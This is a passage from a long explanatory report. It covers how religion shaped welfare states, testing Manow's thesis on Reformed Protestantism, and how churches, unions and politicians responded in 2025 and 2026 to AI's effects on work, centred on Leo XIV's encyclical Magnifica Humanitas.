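Manow's other test compares how rich countries were when they adopted their main social programmes. In each country's average year of adoption, national income per head was $2,584 in Sweden and $3,416 in Germany, but $4,324 in the Netherlands, $5,032 in Britain and $7,018 in the United States. In a statistical comparison of 16 countries, those where more than 15 per cent of people belonged to Reformed churches were substantially richer when they introduced their first major programme. Neither union strength nor the socialist vote explained the difference.

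This test puts countries that industrialised early at a disadvantage. Britain was rich before almost anyone else, so any British law looks late, even when it came before similar laws elsewhere. Manow acknowledges that Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand were early by calendar date.

He also found an effect after the Second World War. Between 1962 and 1989, Reformed countries spent less on social programmes than other rich countries, by 4.7 per cent of national income, after allowing for unemployment, union membership and which parties governed. They had small public pensions and large company pensions. One likely reason is that workers there had set up their own insurance funds early, and the funds' members then resisted compulsory state schemes. British and Swiss unions that defended their funds this way still wanted workplace safety laws, and both countries were ahead of others on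 safety but behind on insurance.

The political history is less one-sided than these figures. In the Netherlands, Kuyper's Antirevolutionary Party belonged to nearly every government from 1901 to 1940 and often voted against social legislation. But one of its ministers, the pastor Syb Talma, got compulsory sickness and disability insurance through parliament in 1913, although the two laws were not both in force until 1930. In Britain, Nonconformist anger over an education law helped the Liberals win the 1906 election, and their government introduced old-age pensions and national insurance.

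A more serious difficulty is that five of Manow's seven countries are English-speaking and had majoritarian elections for most of the period. Iversen and Soskice's model predicts limited welfare in those five without reference to religion. That leaves the Netherlands, whose welfare state grew very generous after 1960, and Switzerland, where referendums and federalism are at least as good an explanation. Manow admits that his measure of Reformed Protestantism overlaps heavily with federalism, second chambers and strong constitutional courts. Reformed beliefs probably slowed Dutch and Swiss social insurance, but the evidence for a general effect is weak.

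A later test also casts doubt on the contrast between Lutherans and other Protestants. *Religion and the Welfare State* (2025), a conference paper, used spending figures from 1995 to 2015 and found that both Lutheran and free Protestantism were associated with lower welfare spending than Catholicism, after controlling for economic and political differences. Manow had expected Lutheran churches to help welfare states grow. The result does not directly contradict his history, because a church's acceptance of state welfare in 1900 may have no connection with how much a country spends a century later.

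Religion may also have shaped welfare states through older institutions, without any party. *The Religious Roots of Modern Poverty Policy* (Kahl 2005) traces differences between countries' social assistance today, the help given to people with no other income, to the poor relief of earlier centuries. Catholics regarded almsgiving as a good work and left much of it to church charities. Lutheran rulers made relief a public duty, and Calvinist authorities put more emphasis on making the poor work. Catholic countries in southern Europe were slow to guarantee a minimum income. France introduced one only in 1988, and Italy still had no national scheme when Manow was writing in 2004. These traditions would explain how a country could insure its regular workers well and still offer little to people who had never held a steady job.

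### Employers, officials and a small number of countries

All the explanations based on parties assume that the electoral system came first. Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007), in *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems*, argue that economic interests determined which countries adopted proportional representation. Where employers and skilled workers already cooperated closely, for example in training, employers had reason to want a system that gave both sides a lasting voice. If that is right, this cooperation could have produced both proportional representation and generous insurance, and the parties would matter less than they seem to. Employers had their own reasons for supporting some insurance, as the German steelmaker Louis Baare's accident insurance proposal showed.

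Manow doubts that economic interests explain the choice of electoral system. By 1919 every country in Western Europe except Britain and France had adopted proportional representation, whatever its economy, which looks more like a general trend than the result of economic interests. Even if employers preferred it, their preference would not explain why Danish benefits were flat-rate and German ones depended on wages. Farmers and Christian democrats still explain that difference better.

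Another possible cause is how well governments could run a welfare programme. A state cannot pay pensions without records of people's ages, or collect contributions without officials who can reach employers. The US Treasury made this argument in 1935 against covering farm and domestic workers. Sweden's clergy were civil servants who had kept registers of their parishioners for centuries. Lutheran countries may therefore have found welfare easier to administer, whatever their churches taught about it. This would still be an effect of the Reformation, but not of religious campaigning or belief.

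No statistical method can fully separate these causes, because there are too few countries. Iversen and Soskice's table contains 804 years of government, but electoral systems rarely changed, so in effect it compares 17 countries, many of which influenced one another. The religious extension of the model rests on even fewer. Of the seven continental countries in Manow's comparison, France, Italy and Switzerland each need a special explanation, and the Netherlands has a flat-rate public pension more typical of Scandinavia. Only Germany, Austria and Belgium fit without much adjustment.

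## What are churches asking governments and employers to do about AI and work?

Pope Leo XIV has made the most detailed church demands about AI and work. He was elected in May 2025 and chose his name in honour of Leo XIII. On 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. One of its five chapters covers work along with truth and freedom, and the last is largely about war. Protestant churches have also made statements about AI, but several have said much more about human identity, worship or control of the technology than about jobs.

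### What Leo XIV wants when a firm automates

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, had already warned that AI often forces workers to adapt to machines, when the machines should support the workers. It also warned that AI could deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. If companies used AI mainly to replace people, a few would gain and many would become poorer.

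In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) demands verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain workers and let them take part in the change whenever an employer introduces automation. Job protection is difficult to verify because someone must estimate how many people the firm would have employed without the machine. German factory inspectors in the 1890s had simpler things to check, such as whether a child was under thirteen or a woman had worked more than eleven hours. A law based on Leo XIV's demand would also have to specify whether a firm is protecting jobs if it shrinks by not replacing people who leave, as the Pacific ports did after 1960.

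Participation could mean anything from receiving information to holding a veto. German works councils, for example, can usually bargain over the piece rates for a new machine but cannot stop the employer from buying it.

Leo XIV also wants open access to training. This matters most to people no employer has a reason to retrain, such as those on short contracts or already out of work. The American retraining programme of 1962 was based on the assumption that jobs were unfilled for lack of qualified people. Training will help much less if AI takes over the new tasks as quickly as people can learn them.

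Leo XIV wants workers to be able to contest algorithmic decisions, such as those that select applicants, assign shifts or rate performance. To do that, a worker has to know that software made the decision, learn the reasons and reach a person with authority to change it. European data protection law has partly provided this since 2018 by letting people contest important decisions that software makes without human involvement. But an employer can sometimes avoid the rule by having a manager approve what the software recommends.

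He asks governments to redistribute income through taxes, and he admits that the older tools of social policy are no longer enough. Contributory insurance may be one example, because Bismarck's system and the many that followed it collect money from wages. If AI moved income from workers to company owners, these systems would lose revenue just as more people needed benefits. A tax on profits or capital could make up the difference, though companies can move profits abroad more easily than they can move a steelworks.

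Finally, Leo XIV wants unions to represent new kinds of workers, some of whom work in the AI industry itself. *Labor Day Statement 2026* (Fabre, 2026) says the encyclical points out that AI depends on poorly paid people who work in harsh conditions and whom the public seldom sees. They include people who label images or screen violent material, often at home and paid per task. The handloom weavers also worked at home, in a trade anyone could enter, and they never found a way to keep their rates up.

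### Why he thinks cash aid is not enough

Leo XIV considers cash aid an insufficient answer to unemployment. In Catholic teaching, work is a source of income and also a way to take part in God's creation and contribute to other people's lives. In a November 2026 speech in Buenos Aires, Leo said that depriving people of work denies them an income, gravely wounds their dignity, and takes away their capacity to contribute to society (El Pregonero, *León XIV*, 2026). Cash aid can replace only the income. Pope Francis reached the same conclusion in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, where he wrote that financial help for the poor should be provisional and that the aim should be a dignified life through work.

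Yet Leo XIV also asks for redistribution and new rights to essential goods. These positions are compatible if people have two separate claims on society, one to what they need to live and one to work. The first claim holds even for people without a job because, as John Paul II had argued, the earth's goods are for everyone. A government that paid displaced workers an adequate income would then still owe them a chance to work.

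It may not be possible to provide everyone with a job. If AI could do most paid tasks more cheaply than people, governments would have to subsidise jobs, shorten the working week or hire many more people themselves. Some of the resulting jobs might exist only to keep people busy, and these probably wouldn't give anyone the dignity Leo XIV has in mind. In a homily in September 2026, Cardinal Robert McElroy, the archbishop of Washington, asked, "Will there be meaningful work left?" and answered, "No one knows" (Olea, 2026, *Cardinal McElroy warns AI will transform work*).

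The Church could also count more activities as work. In Buenos Aires, Leo XIV praised housework and the people who look after children without pay in poor neighbourhoods. But if unpaid care has the same dignity as a job, the case against a guaranteed income is weaker, because the income would support work by letting people afford to do more unpaid care.

Francis had come close to this argument. In April 2020 he wrote to the "popular movements", organisations of street vendors, waste pickers and other people in insecure work, that it might be time to consider a universal basic wage. Commentators disagreed about whether he meant pay for those workers or an income for everybody. In October 2021 he told the same movements that a basic income and a shorter working day were both worth considering. He thought shorter hours would let more people find work, so he was not proposing to replace work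 with payments. The American National Council of Churches had been less concerned about payments replacing work when it endorsed a guaranteed income in 1968.

### How the demands differ from those of 1891

| | *Rerum Novarum* (1891) | *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people in work | Workers' associations should try to arrange a steady supply of work | Employers that automate should protect jobs in ways that others can verify |
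| Conditions at work | Hours suited to workers' strength, Sunday rest, no young children in factories | Workers should be able to contest algorithmic decisions |
| Skills | No comparable demand | Retraining, and open access to training |
| Income | A wage that can support a frugal worker | Redistribution through tax, and new rights to essential goods |
| Workers' organisations | Associations, preferably Catholic ones | Unions that also represent new kinds of worker |

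Jobs and training take up much more of Leo XIV's programme than of Leo XIII's, because Leo XIII wrote mainly about people who suffered from their work, while Leo XIV has to consider people who may have no work at all. He still makes the older demands. According to OSV News, in a November 2025 message to Argentine manufacturers he quoted Leo XIII's condemnation of employers who "grind men down with excessive labor" and repeated that workers have a right to a just wage and to form unions.

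The popes' views have changed most on public money. Leo XIII relied mainly on charity and workers' own associations, whereas Leo XIV gives the tax system a much larger role. Some of Leo XIV's demands, such as a right to contest an algorithm's decision, would cost governments little, as limits on factory hours did. But open training and redistribution need money every year, and reforms of that kind most divided Christians before 1914.

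### The American bishops

The American bishops have adopted the pope's aims but have not proposed legislation. Shelton Fabre, the archbishop of Louisville, issued their Labor Day statement in September 2026 as chairman of the committee on domestic justice. He asked for worker participation, transparency and accountability in the development of AI, and for protection of good jobs and retraining "where needed". He also wanted to correct the imbalances of power that technology makes worse. He said that the Church, government, unions and companies share responsibility for this, but did not say what each should do.

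The 2026 statement is closer in specificity to the Protestant Social Creed of 1908 than to the Catholic Bishops' Program of 1919, which proposed specific laws that politicians could adopt or reject. A member of Congress could support everything in the 2026 statement and still vote either way on almost any bill about AI.

Fabre was more specific about whom AI might harm. He wrote that roughly a quarter of American workers earn low wages, and that 72 per cent of them lack stable and secure jobs. He added that AI has affected young people most so far, but the evidence for that is mixed. Stanford researchers found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But Canada's national statistics office found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI was probably not the only cause.

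The bishops had addressed the subject a year earlier, in the 2025 Labor Day statement. In it, Borys Gudziak, the Ukrainian Catholic archbishop of Philadelphia, said that immigrants, farm labourers, low-wage earners and young people are the workers who often suffer most from economic disruption. *Protect the Dignity of Workers as Use of Artificial Intelligence Increases*, a press release from the bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes him as saying that Catholics should insist on sharing the benefits equitably.

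The US Catholic bishops appealed to legislators most directly in June 2025, when the chairmen of six of their committees wrote to Congress. According to USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*, the letter covered seven subjects: labour and the economy, family life, healthcare, education, politics, war and the environment. The bishops' communications committee also supports a law on AI ethics covering data protection, accountability, bias and AI's effect on employment.

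McElroy went further than the conference by predicting that millions of people would lose their present jobs within ten years. He wanted workers to have a voice in government and business decisions about automation. He was speaking at a Mass organised by the Catholic Labor Network, shortly after he and other cardinals had met the leaders of AI teams in Silicon Valley.

### Leo XIV in Argentina

On 9 November 2026, Leo XIV told a gathering of employers, unionists and members of popular movements at the Catholic university in Buenos Aires that work is not an instrument of conflict and that everyone helps build society through it. The Vatican published the speech in *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina* (Leo XIV, 2026).

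Pope Leo XIV warned that AI and unregulated automation could put many jobs at risk, and he asked for stable public policies to support full employment. Lejtman's *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (2026) reports that he said access to work for all must remain a priority of public policy. This was a pointed request in Argentina, where President Javier Milei was cutting public spending. Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Unregulated AI Threatening Jobs and Workers' Dignity* (2026) adds that the pope wanted people to judge an economic model partly by whether they could find work under it. Milei's supporters could reply that lower inflation and a smaller state would eventually create more jobs. That reply would be compatible with the pope's test, provided that people did find work.

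Leo XIV told employers that their work is a noble vocation if they accept that property has a social function. He said a company that treats profit as the only measure of success becomes a "structure of sin" that excludes people. He called unions indispensable when they defend people who have no voice, but told them to reach workers in insecure and informal jobs. He praised waste pickers, peasants and artisans who organise themselves instead of waiting for help from the state.

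Leo XIV also extended the principle of subsidiarity, which Pius XI had directed chiefly at the state, to large corporations. He said that both should support local communities and associations, and that neither should take over what these groups can do. This principle could justify limits on companies whose AI systems replace many small firms or local services, although he did not propose any such limits in the speech.

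### Protestant positions

No single leader speaks for Protestants, so their positions come from separate councils, synods and letters. In June 2023, the central committee of the World Council of Churches called on governments to regulate AI. In Germany, the federation of the main Protestant churches published *Freiheit digital* in 2021, a memorandum that applies each of the Ten Commandments to digital life and so covers work alongside subjects such as violence, sexuality and truth. In Britain, Steven Croft, the Anglican bishop of Oxford, sat on a House of Lords committee that in 2018 recommended retraining for people whose jobs AI would change, though this was a parliamentary recommendation rather than a church programme.

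In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, the ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Donald Trump, urging him to support useful AI tools but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody could control. Their main concern was control of the technology, and a government could fully address that concern without protecting any worker's job from ordinary office software.

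The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has been discussing AI for longer than most churches. In 2019 its ethics commission published a statement of principles signed by more than 65 evangelical leaders. The signatories accepted that AI could enhance work but said it must not "usurp or subvert" the stewardship God has given to humanity, according to WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI*. The statement's article on work said that churches have a responsibility to help care for people who lose their jobs and to encourage employers and governments to invest in people. It also rejected lives of pure leisure, even if society became rich enough to afford them. The pope largely agrees on that point, and neither he nor the evangelicals would be satisfied with a guaranteed income that left people with nothing to do.

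The Southern Baptist Convention's own 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, is less specific. Delegates stated that human value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". They called on government and industry to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment", but asked for no particular employment policy. Catholics agree that people keep their dignity when they lose their jobs, but Leo XIV regards the loss of work as an injury to that dignity, which governments must therefore try to prevent.

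Since then, Southern Baptists have concentrated on how churches themselves should use AI. In its 2025 guide, the ethics commission warned pastors not to let AI replace them in preaching (Christianity Daily, *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*). In April 2026, Lifeway, the denomination's publisher, brought pastors and professors together to write the Brentwood Statement, a guide to AI for Christian ministers (Lifeway, 2026).

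None of the eleven resolutions in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) dealt with AI and employment. So far, Southern Baptists have defended the pastor's job against AI more specifically than any other job. One of the resolutions affirmed that digital tools can help a church but "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members".

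## Who is working with the churches on AI and jobs, and who opposes them?

American unions are the churches' most active partners on AI and work. Since 2025 they have held events with Catholic leaders, quoted the pope in their campaigns and asked Congress for similar rules. There is no sign yet that the partnership has changed a law or a union contract. The clearest change so far is in the American bishops' investment policy.

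### American unions

The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, welcomed *Magnifica Humanitas* as soon as the Vatican released it on 25 May 2026. In the federation's *Pope Leo XIV's 'First Encyclical' On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said the encyclical echoed working people's fears. People's World's *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo's denunciation of AI's danger* (2026) quotes her warning that AI could be "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She also said the labour movement had already advocated the principles in the pope's guardrails. People's World's *AFL-CIO's Shuler* reports that in January, at Georgetown University, she argued that unions were "not anti-technology" and that their contracts could protect workers from AI.

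Chicago union leaders met Pope Leo XIV, who comes from the area, in October 2025 and planned to discuss AI, migration and the environment with Vatican staff, according to The Record's *Pope meets pilgrimage of Chicago labor union leaders*. The Chicago Federation of Labor then submitted *Resolution 23* (2026) to the AFL-CIO, the national union federation. The resolution honoured the pope as "an ally to labor" but did not mention AI.

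AI dominated much of the conversation at the AFL-CIO's convention that June. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders of the federation's 65 member unions called for significant regulation and thought both parties' plans for protecting workers fell short. But they also saw jobs for their members in building data centres. A construction union may therefore want the AI industry to grow, while an office workers' union may want to slow it down.

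In September 2026 Shuler spoke at a Vatican conference. *As AI reshapes the workplace* (Idakwo, 2026) reports that union and church leaders there asked for collective bargaining, social dialogue and human oversight of AI. Shuler said the encyclical "could have been a document written by the trade union movement" in an interview for *AFL-CIO president* (O'Connell, 2026). *At Vatican conference, labor leader critiques AI execs* (McLellan, 2026) reports that she thought the Church offered unions the power to bring people together and "validation that humanity has to be at the center". Both could be useful to a union, because employers and officials who would ignore its invitation may accept one from the Vatican, though neither obliges an employer to sign an agreement.

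The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and warehouse workers, held an event on AI and automation in 2025 that the Catholic Church cosponsored, according to RealClearBooks' *Why Is Organized Labor So Catholic?* One of the union's main aims is a law requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed it both times.

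Unions won the AI restrictions in American contracts by bargaining. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023, and studios can no longer require them to use AI. East Coast dockworkers negotiated arbitration procedures for automated technology in 2025, according to Catholic World Report's *Labor Unions, the Church, AI, and Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Both agreements came before the encyclical, and the churches had no visible part in either.

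### Germany and the Philippines

German church leaders and unions began pressing for binding rules on decisions made by machines within weeks of the encyclical, according to *Catholic Church Warns on AI* (2026). The DGB union federation had asked in 2020 for employees to have a say from the planning stage. Works councils already have some rights over AI, but fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council, so a general law would mainly help those without one.

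The German churches and their charities also employ more than a million people and are exempt from the national law on works councils. Their staff elect representatives under separate church rules, and the churches have long resisted strikes. A union that wanted to bargain over AI in a Catholic hospital would be bargaining against the church, which is otherwise its ally.

In the Philippines, the labour research institute EILER used the encyclical to call for worker protections. Sunday Examiner's *Labour groups cite Magnifica Humanitas in call for Philippine worker protections* (2026) reports that EILER was especially worried about outsourced office work (including call centres), which produces about 7 per cent of the country's income. In 2025, American senators from both parties introduced a bill to discourage companies from moving call-centre jobs abroad. The Catholic Church has members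 in both countries, and a general demand to protect jobs leaves open whose jobs to protect.

### The Jesuits' letter and the bishops' lobbying

On 2 June 2026 the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States sent congressional leaders a letter suggesting legislation based on the encyclical. Chris Kellerman, the priest who wrote the letter, told America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, that he wanted to give Congress something easier to use than the roughly 42,000-word encyclical. The letter covered inequality, defence, children and workers' rights, among other subjects. The Jesuits planned to follow it with meetings in Congress and to involve their wider network in lobbying.

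Kellerman said the Church had to avoid technical instructions beyond its expertise and principles too vague for lawmakers to use. Doing both is difficult on the question of whether a federal AI law should override state laws, on which Kellerman acknowledged that the pope takes no side.

In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO and about 40 other organisations asked Congress for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. The signatories listed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) included the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and a ministry of the United Church of Christ, but not the Catholic bishops' conference. Whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling matters because most American AI rules are state laws. A member of Congress could write the pope's principles into a federal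 act that also abolished stronger protections in some states.

The bishops' conference has its own lobbyists. One of them, Anthony Granado, said in National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* that everyone he talked to was excited about the pope. But politicians have little reason to be cool towards a popular pope, and their enthusiasm had not yet advanced a bill. The conference considers the Kids Online Safety Act a "good start", but as of June 2026 the bill had been stuck in the Senate since 2025, despite having 76 cosponsors from both parties.

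Minnesota's bishops have had more success. The state enacted a law they supported that requires parental consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. They also supported a bill to stop minors from using AI chatbots for recreation, but it failed. Neither measure dealt with employment.

By September the national conference had formed an AI task force and begun meeting technology executives, according to Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*. Oscar Cantú, whose diocese of San Jose includes much of Silicon Valley, chairs it. He described five areas of work to the bishops in November, which The Tablet's *Young Adults, AI, Migrants, Racial Justice and Updated Pro-Life Plan* (2026) lists:

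- training for bishops and diocesan leaders;
- AI literacy in Catholic schools;
- lobbying for clear limits on how companies develop and use AI;
- continued talks with the technology industry;
- a "theology of human dignity for the digital age".

The group's lobbying covers employment. Stanley (2026) reports in *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* that Cantú promised the group would keep monitoring AI's effects on labour and speaking up for workers. But the bishops are particularly concerned about young people's use of AI. Cantú has also said that bishops "don't know much" about technology, though they are learning quickly.

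Cantú told his colleagues that *Rerum Novarum* had ultimately led to minimum wage laws, social security and limits on child labour, and that the new encyclical called for similar work. This gives Leo XIII's encyclical too much credit, since some of these protections predated it and the later ones had many other supporters. The Catholic reformers who helped usually worked for years on specific bills, which the task force has barely begun to do.

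### The bishops' investment rules

On 18 November 2026 the American bishops voted 217 to 0, with one abstention, to approve new guidelines for investing their conference's money. The guidelines include a section on AI, according to InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión* (2026). Christian (2026) reports in *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto* that dioceses and religious orders can choose whether to use them. Ten bishops voted against the previous revision in 2021.

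The conference will no longer invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". According to Stanley, it will also encourage companies to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The investment ban is a real restriction, but the quoted test could exclude nearly every AI developer or none, depending on how the conference's investment managers apply it. As Stanley describes it, the ban covers companies that design, develop or manufacture AI, so it would apparently not cover an insurer that replaces its clerks with someone else's software.

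Investors who sell their shares also lose their vote, so Shelton Fabre, the archbishop who presented the guidelines, called shareholder action an important strategy alongside selling. Shareholders can propose and vote on resolutions, such as a request for a report on how a company's AI affects its staff. The votes are usually advisory, but a large minority can embarrass managers into acting. In 2024, an AFL-CIO investment fund proposed that Apple report on its use of AI, and the proposal won more than a third of the vote.

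Catholic investors have long tried to influence the companies they invest in, and nuns were among the early advocates of socially responsible investment in North America. *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility* (2026), from the Catholic investment manager CBIS, describes using investors' influence to help shape AI. This approach is slow, and at companies such as Meta and Alphabet the founders hold shares with extra votes, which limits other investors' influence.

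The Church could act more directly as an employer. Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients on any given day, according to figures Stanley quotes from the Catholic Health Association. They could promise their nurses and clerks retraining, or a say over new software, without waiting for Congress. One of the task force's consultants, the bioethicist Charles Camosy, works mainly on keeping human beings at the centre of healthcare, and his work could lead to such promises.

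### Asking for a religious exemption

*Catholic Church Warns on AI* also covers American workers who have asked, on religious grounds, to be excused from using AI at work. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate an employee's sincere religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Groff v. DeJoy*, the case of an evangelical postman who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that the burden would be substantial for its business as a whole.

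The employee's church does not have to share the belief, which matters for Catholics because Leo XIV does not forbid using AI. An employer could probably excuse someone more easily from an optional writing tool than from a system the whole office relies on.

An exemption protects only the worker who receives it, and only from having to use the technology. The employer may still introduce AI for everyone else and later decide that it needs fewer people. For most workers worried about their jobs, an exemption is therefore a weak substitute for a contract.

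### Why AI companies are talking to the churches

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation in Rome. HRD's *Pope wades into the great AI vs employment debate* describes him as frank about his industry. The other technology executives in the audience stayed silent, according to People's World.

One view is that the companies want moral guidance. Stanley reports that as executives warn about AI's dangers and debate how to build morally good models, they increasingly seek advice from religious leaders. Developers have to decide how a model should respond to someone who is grieving or suicidal, and clergy have long had such conversations. Some companies have also asked for limits on themselves. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing". In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We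 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

The other view is that the companies want approval. Appearing beside the pope is an easy way for a company to improve its reputation, and it may help the company influence regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

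An earlier agreement, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, gives the sceptics some support. Microsoft and IBM signed it with the Vatican's academy for bioethics in 2020. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. None of them specifically protects jobs, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025 without clearly violating any of them. The company's 2023 agreement with the AFL-CIO was more practical, since it included a framework for Microsoft to stay neutral when its workers tried to organise.

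A company can want both guidance and approval, so its motives are hard to establish from outside. Its willingness to spend money is better evidence. In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3 per cent, for the government to redistribute. The tax would cost Anthropic money and resembles the redistribution Leo XIV wants. But Amodei proposed it a year before the encyclical, so it does not show that the Church changed the company's position. Kochan, in *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, suggests also judging firms by whether they work with their employees to add to their skills instead of replacing them.

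### Conservatives who want limits

Some of the churches' potential allies are on the populist right. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), the consultant Devan Patel argues that many conservatives share the pope's suspicion of Silicon Valley, his concern for children and his preference for meaningful work over long-term aid. Patel admits these conservatives and the pope disagree about military AI, and that the pope's worries about concentrated wealth are hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's deregulation.

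Evangelical leaders such as Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez also want limits on AI, but they agree with the Catholic bishops more on safety and children than on wages.

This alliance has been most effective at blocking proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans who wanted to protect children or their states' powers voted with Democrats who also wanted to protect workers, without having to agree on what the states should do. Trump tried to restrain state regulation by executive order that December.

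Passing a law requires more agreement, and most of the proposals that conservatives and church lobbyists mention are about children.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make employers report jobs lost to AI |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Require safety features for minors and more control for parents |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Give AI developers a duty of care towards minors |
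| CHATBOT Act | Strengthen parents' oversight of AI chatbots |

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the jobs bill in November 2025, and it was still before the Senate in June 2026. Both sides can support it because it would only collect information. Conservatives who dislike welfare spending and socialists who want more of it would both like to know how many jobs AI has ended. But employers would have to judge whether AI caused each job loss, and some would have reasons to distort the answer.

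The parties disagree more about what to do with the information. In June, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to give the public a 50 per cent stake in AI companies. Few Republicans are likely to support it, even if they dislike Silicon Valley.

### The case against the churches' demands

George Schultze, a Jesuit writing in Catholic World Report, makes a Christian case for optimism. He points out that machines replaced telephone and lift operators, yet England and France now have more people in work than ever. He expects AI to bring similar benefits, though he thinks it will change working life dramatically. He also notes that American workers have not faced massive layoffs. On this view, governments that protect existing jobs too firmly would delay the growth that creates new ones.

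The employment figures partly support him. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies attributed to AI, a small number in a workforce of about 170 million. But the count excludes jobs that companies never filled. Britain's total employment also grew while the handloom weavers were being ruined, so a good long-run average may do little to help the workers who are displaced.

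Free-market Christians can also appeal to subsidiarity. A firm and its staff know more about their work than a federal agency does, and families and congregations can often help someone sooner. This is a good argument against detailed federal rules. It is less convincing where workers have no union and the firm decides alone, because then the smaller body that subsidiarity should protect hardly exists.

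Investors and companies worry most about lost growth. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying medical and other advances. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also promised that AI would make workers more productive and not replace them. Three months later, according to Patel, he said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI but that the Church was. These positions conflict once the pope goes beyond advising people's consciences and asks for laws.

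Companies add that 50 different sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small firms. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but it leaves open how strict the standard should be. In their letter to Congress, the unions and their allies said the industry and its investors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a year trying to block state laws.

The argument about China is that if rules slow American companies, Chinese ones will take the lead, and other countries will rely on technology designed under a government that practises mass surveillance. Patel shares this fear, but he thinks the Vatican could help the United States by offering other countries a moral alternative to the Chinese model. The argument is strongest against measures that reduce investment in new models, such as a heavy tax on AI companies. It is much weaker against a warehouse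 worker's right to challenge a schedule set by software, since that right would hardly affect how fast anyone develops AI.

Peter Thiel, an investor and a Christian, objects on religious grounds. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist could gain power by promising safety from dangerous technology. He mainly attacked global control of science, and his argument has little bearing on retraining or works councils. Still, Christians who agree that AI raises a spiritual question can draw opposite political conclusions.

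### What the 2026 midterms showed

Voters broadly favour more regulation. In a 2026 University of Pennsylvania study that the National Catholic Register cites, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The November 2026 elections were a chance to see whether such opinions affected how they voted.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). But the publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

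Local contests may have been different because people can see a data centre and vote against it. Someone who cannot find a first job may not know whether AI is the reason, and in a national election AI competes with every other issue. With unemployment at 4 per cent, most voters had not lost work to AI. There is no evidence yet that churchgoers voted differently because of what their leaders said about AI.

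The elections may still affect legislation. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well, which gives politicians less reason to fear the industry's money. It said strong AI laws had become much more likely, though they would need Trump's signature. Any bill lapses if the old Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, so supporters of the Hawley–Warner bill may have to introduce it again.

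## Do the conditions that gave religious movements influence still hold?

The churches and unions that now campaign together on AI are much smaller than they were when they helped build works councils and social insurance. Europe's Christian democratic parties have shrunk too. Electoral rules have changed least, but they help churches less without a strong religious party.

### Members, unions and parties

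| | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who belong to a church, synagogue or mosque | 70% (1999) | 47% (2020) |
| German Catholics at Mass on an ordinary Sunday | about 50% (1950) | 6.6% (2024) |
| American employees in a union | about 33% (mid-1950s) | 9.9% (2024) |
| German employees in a union | about 35% (1960) | about 15% (early 2020s) |
| Vote for German Christian Democrats | 50.2% (1957) | 28.5% (2025) |
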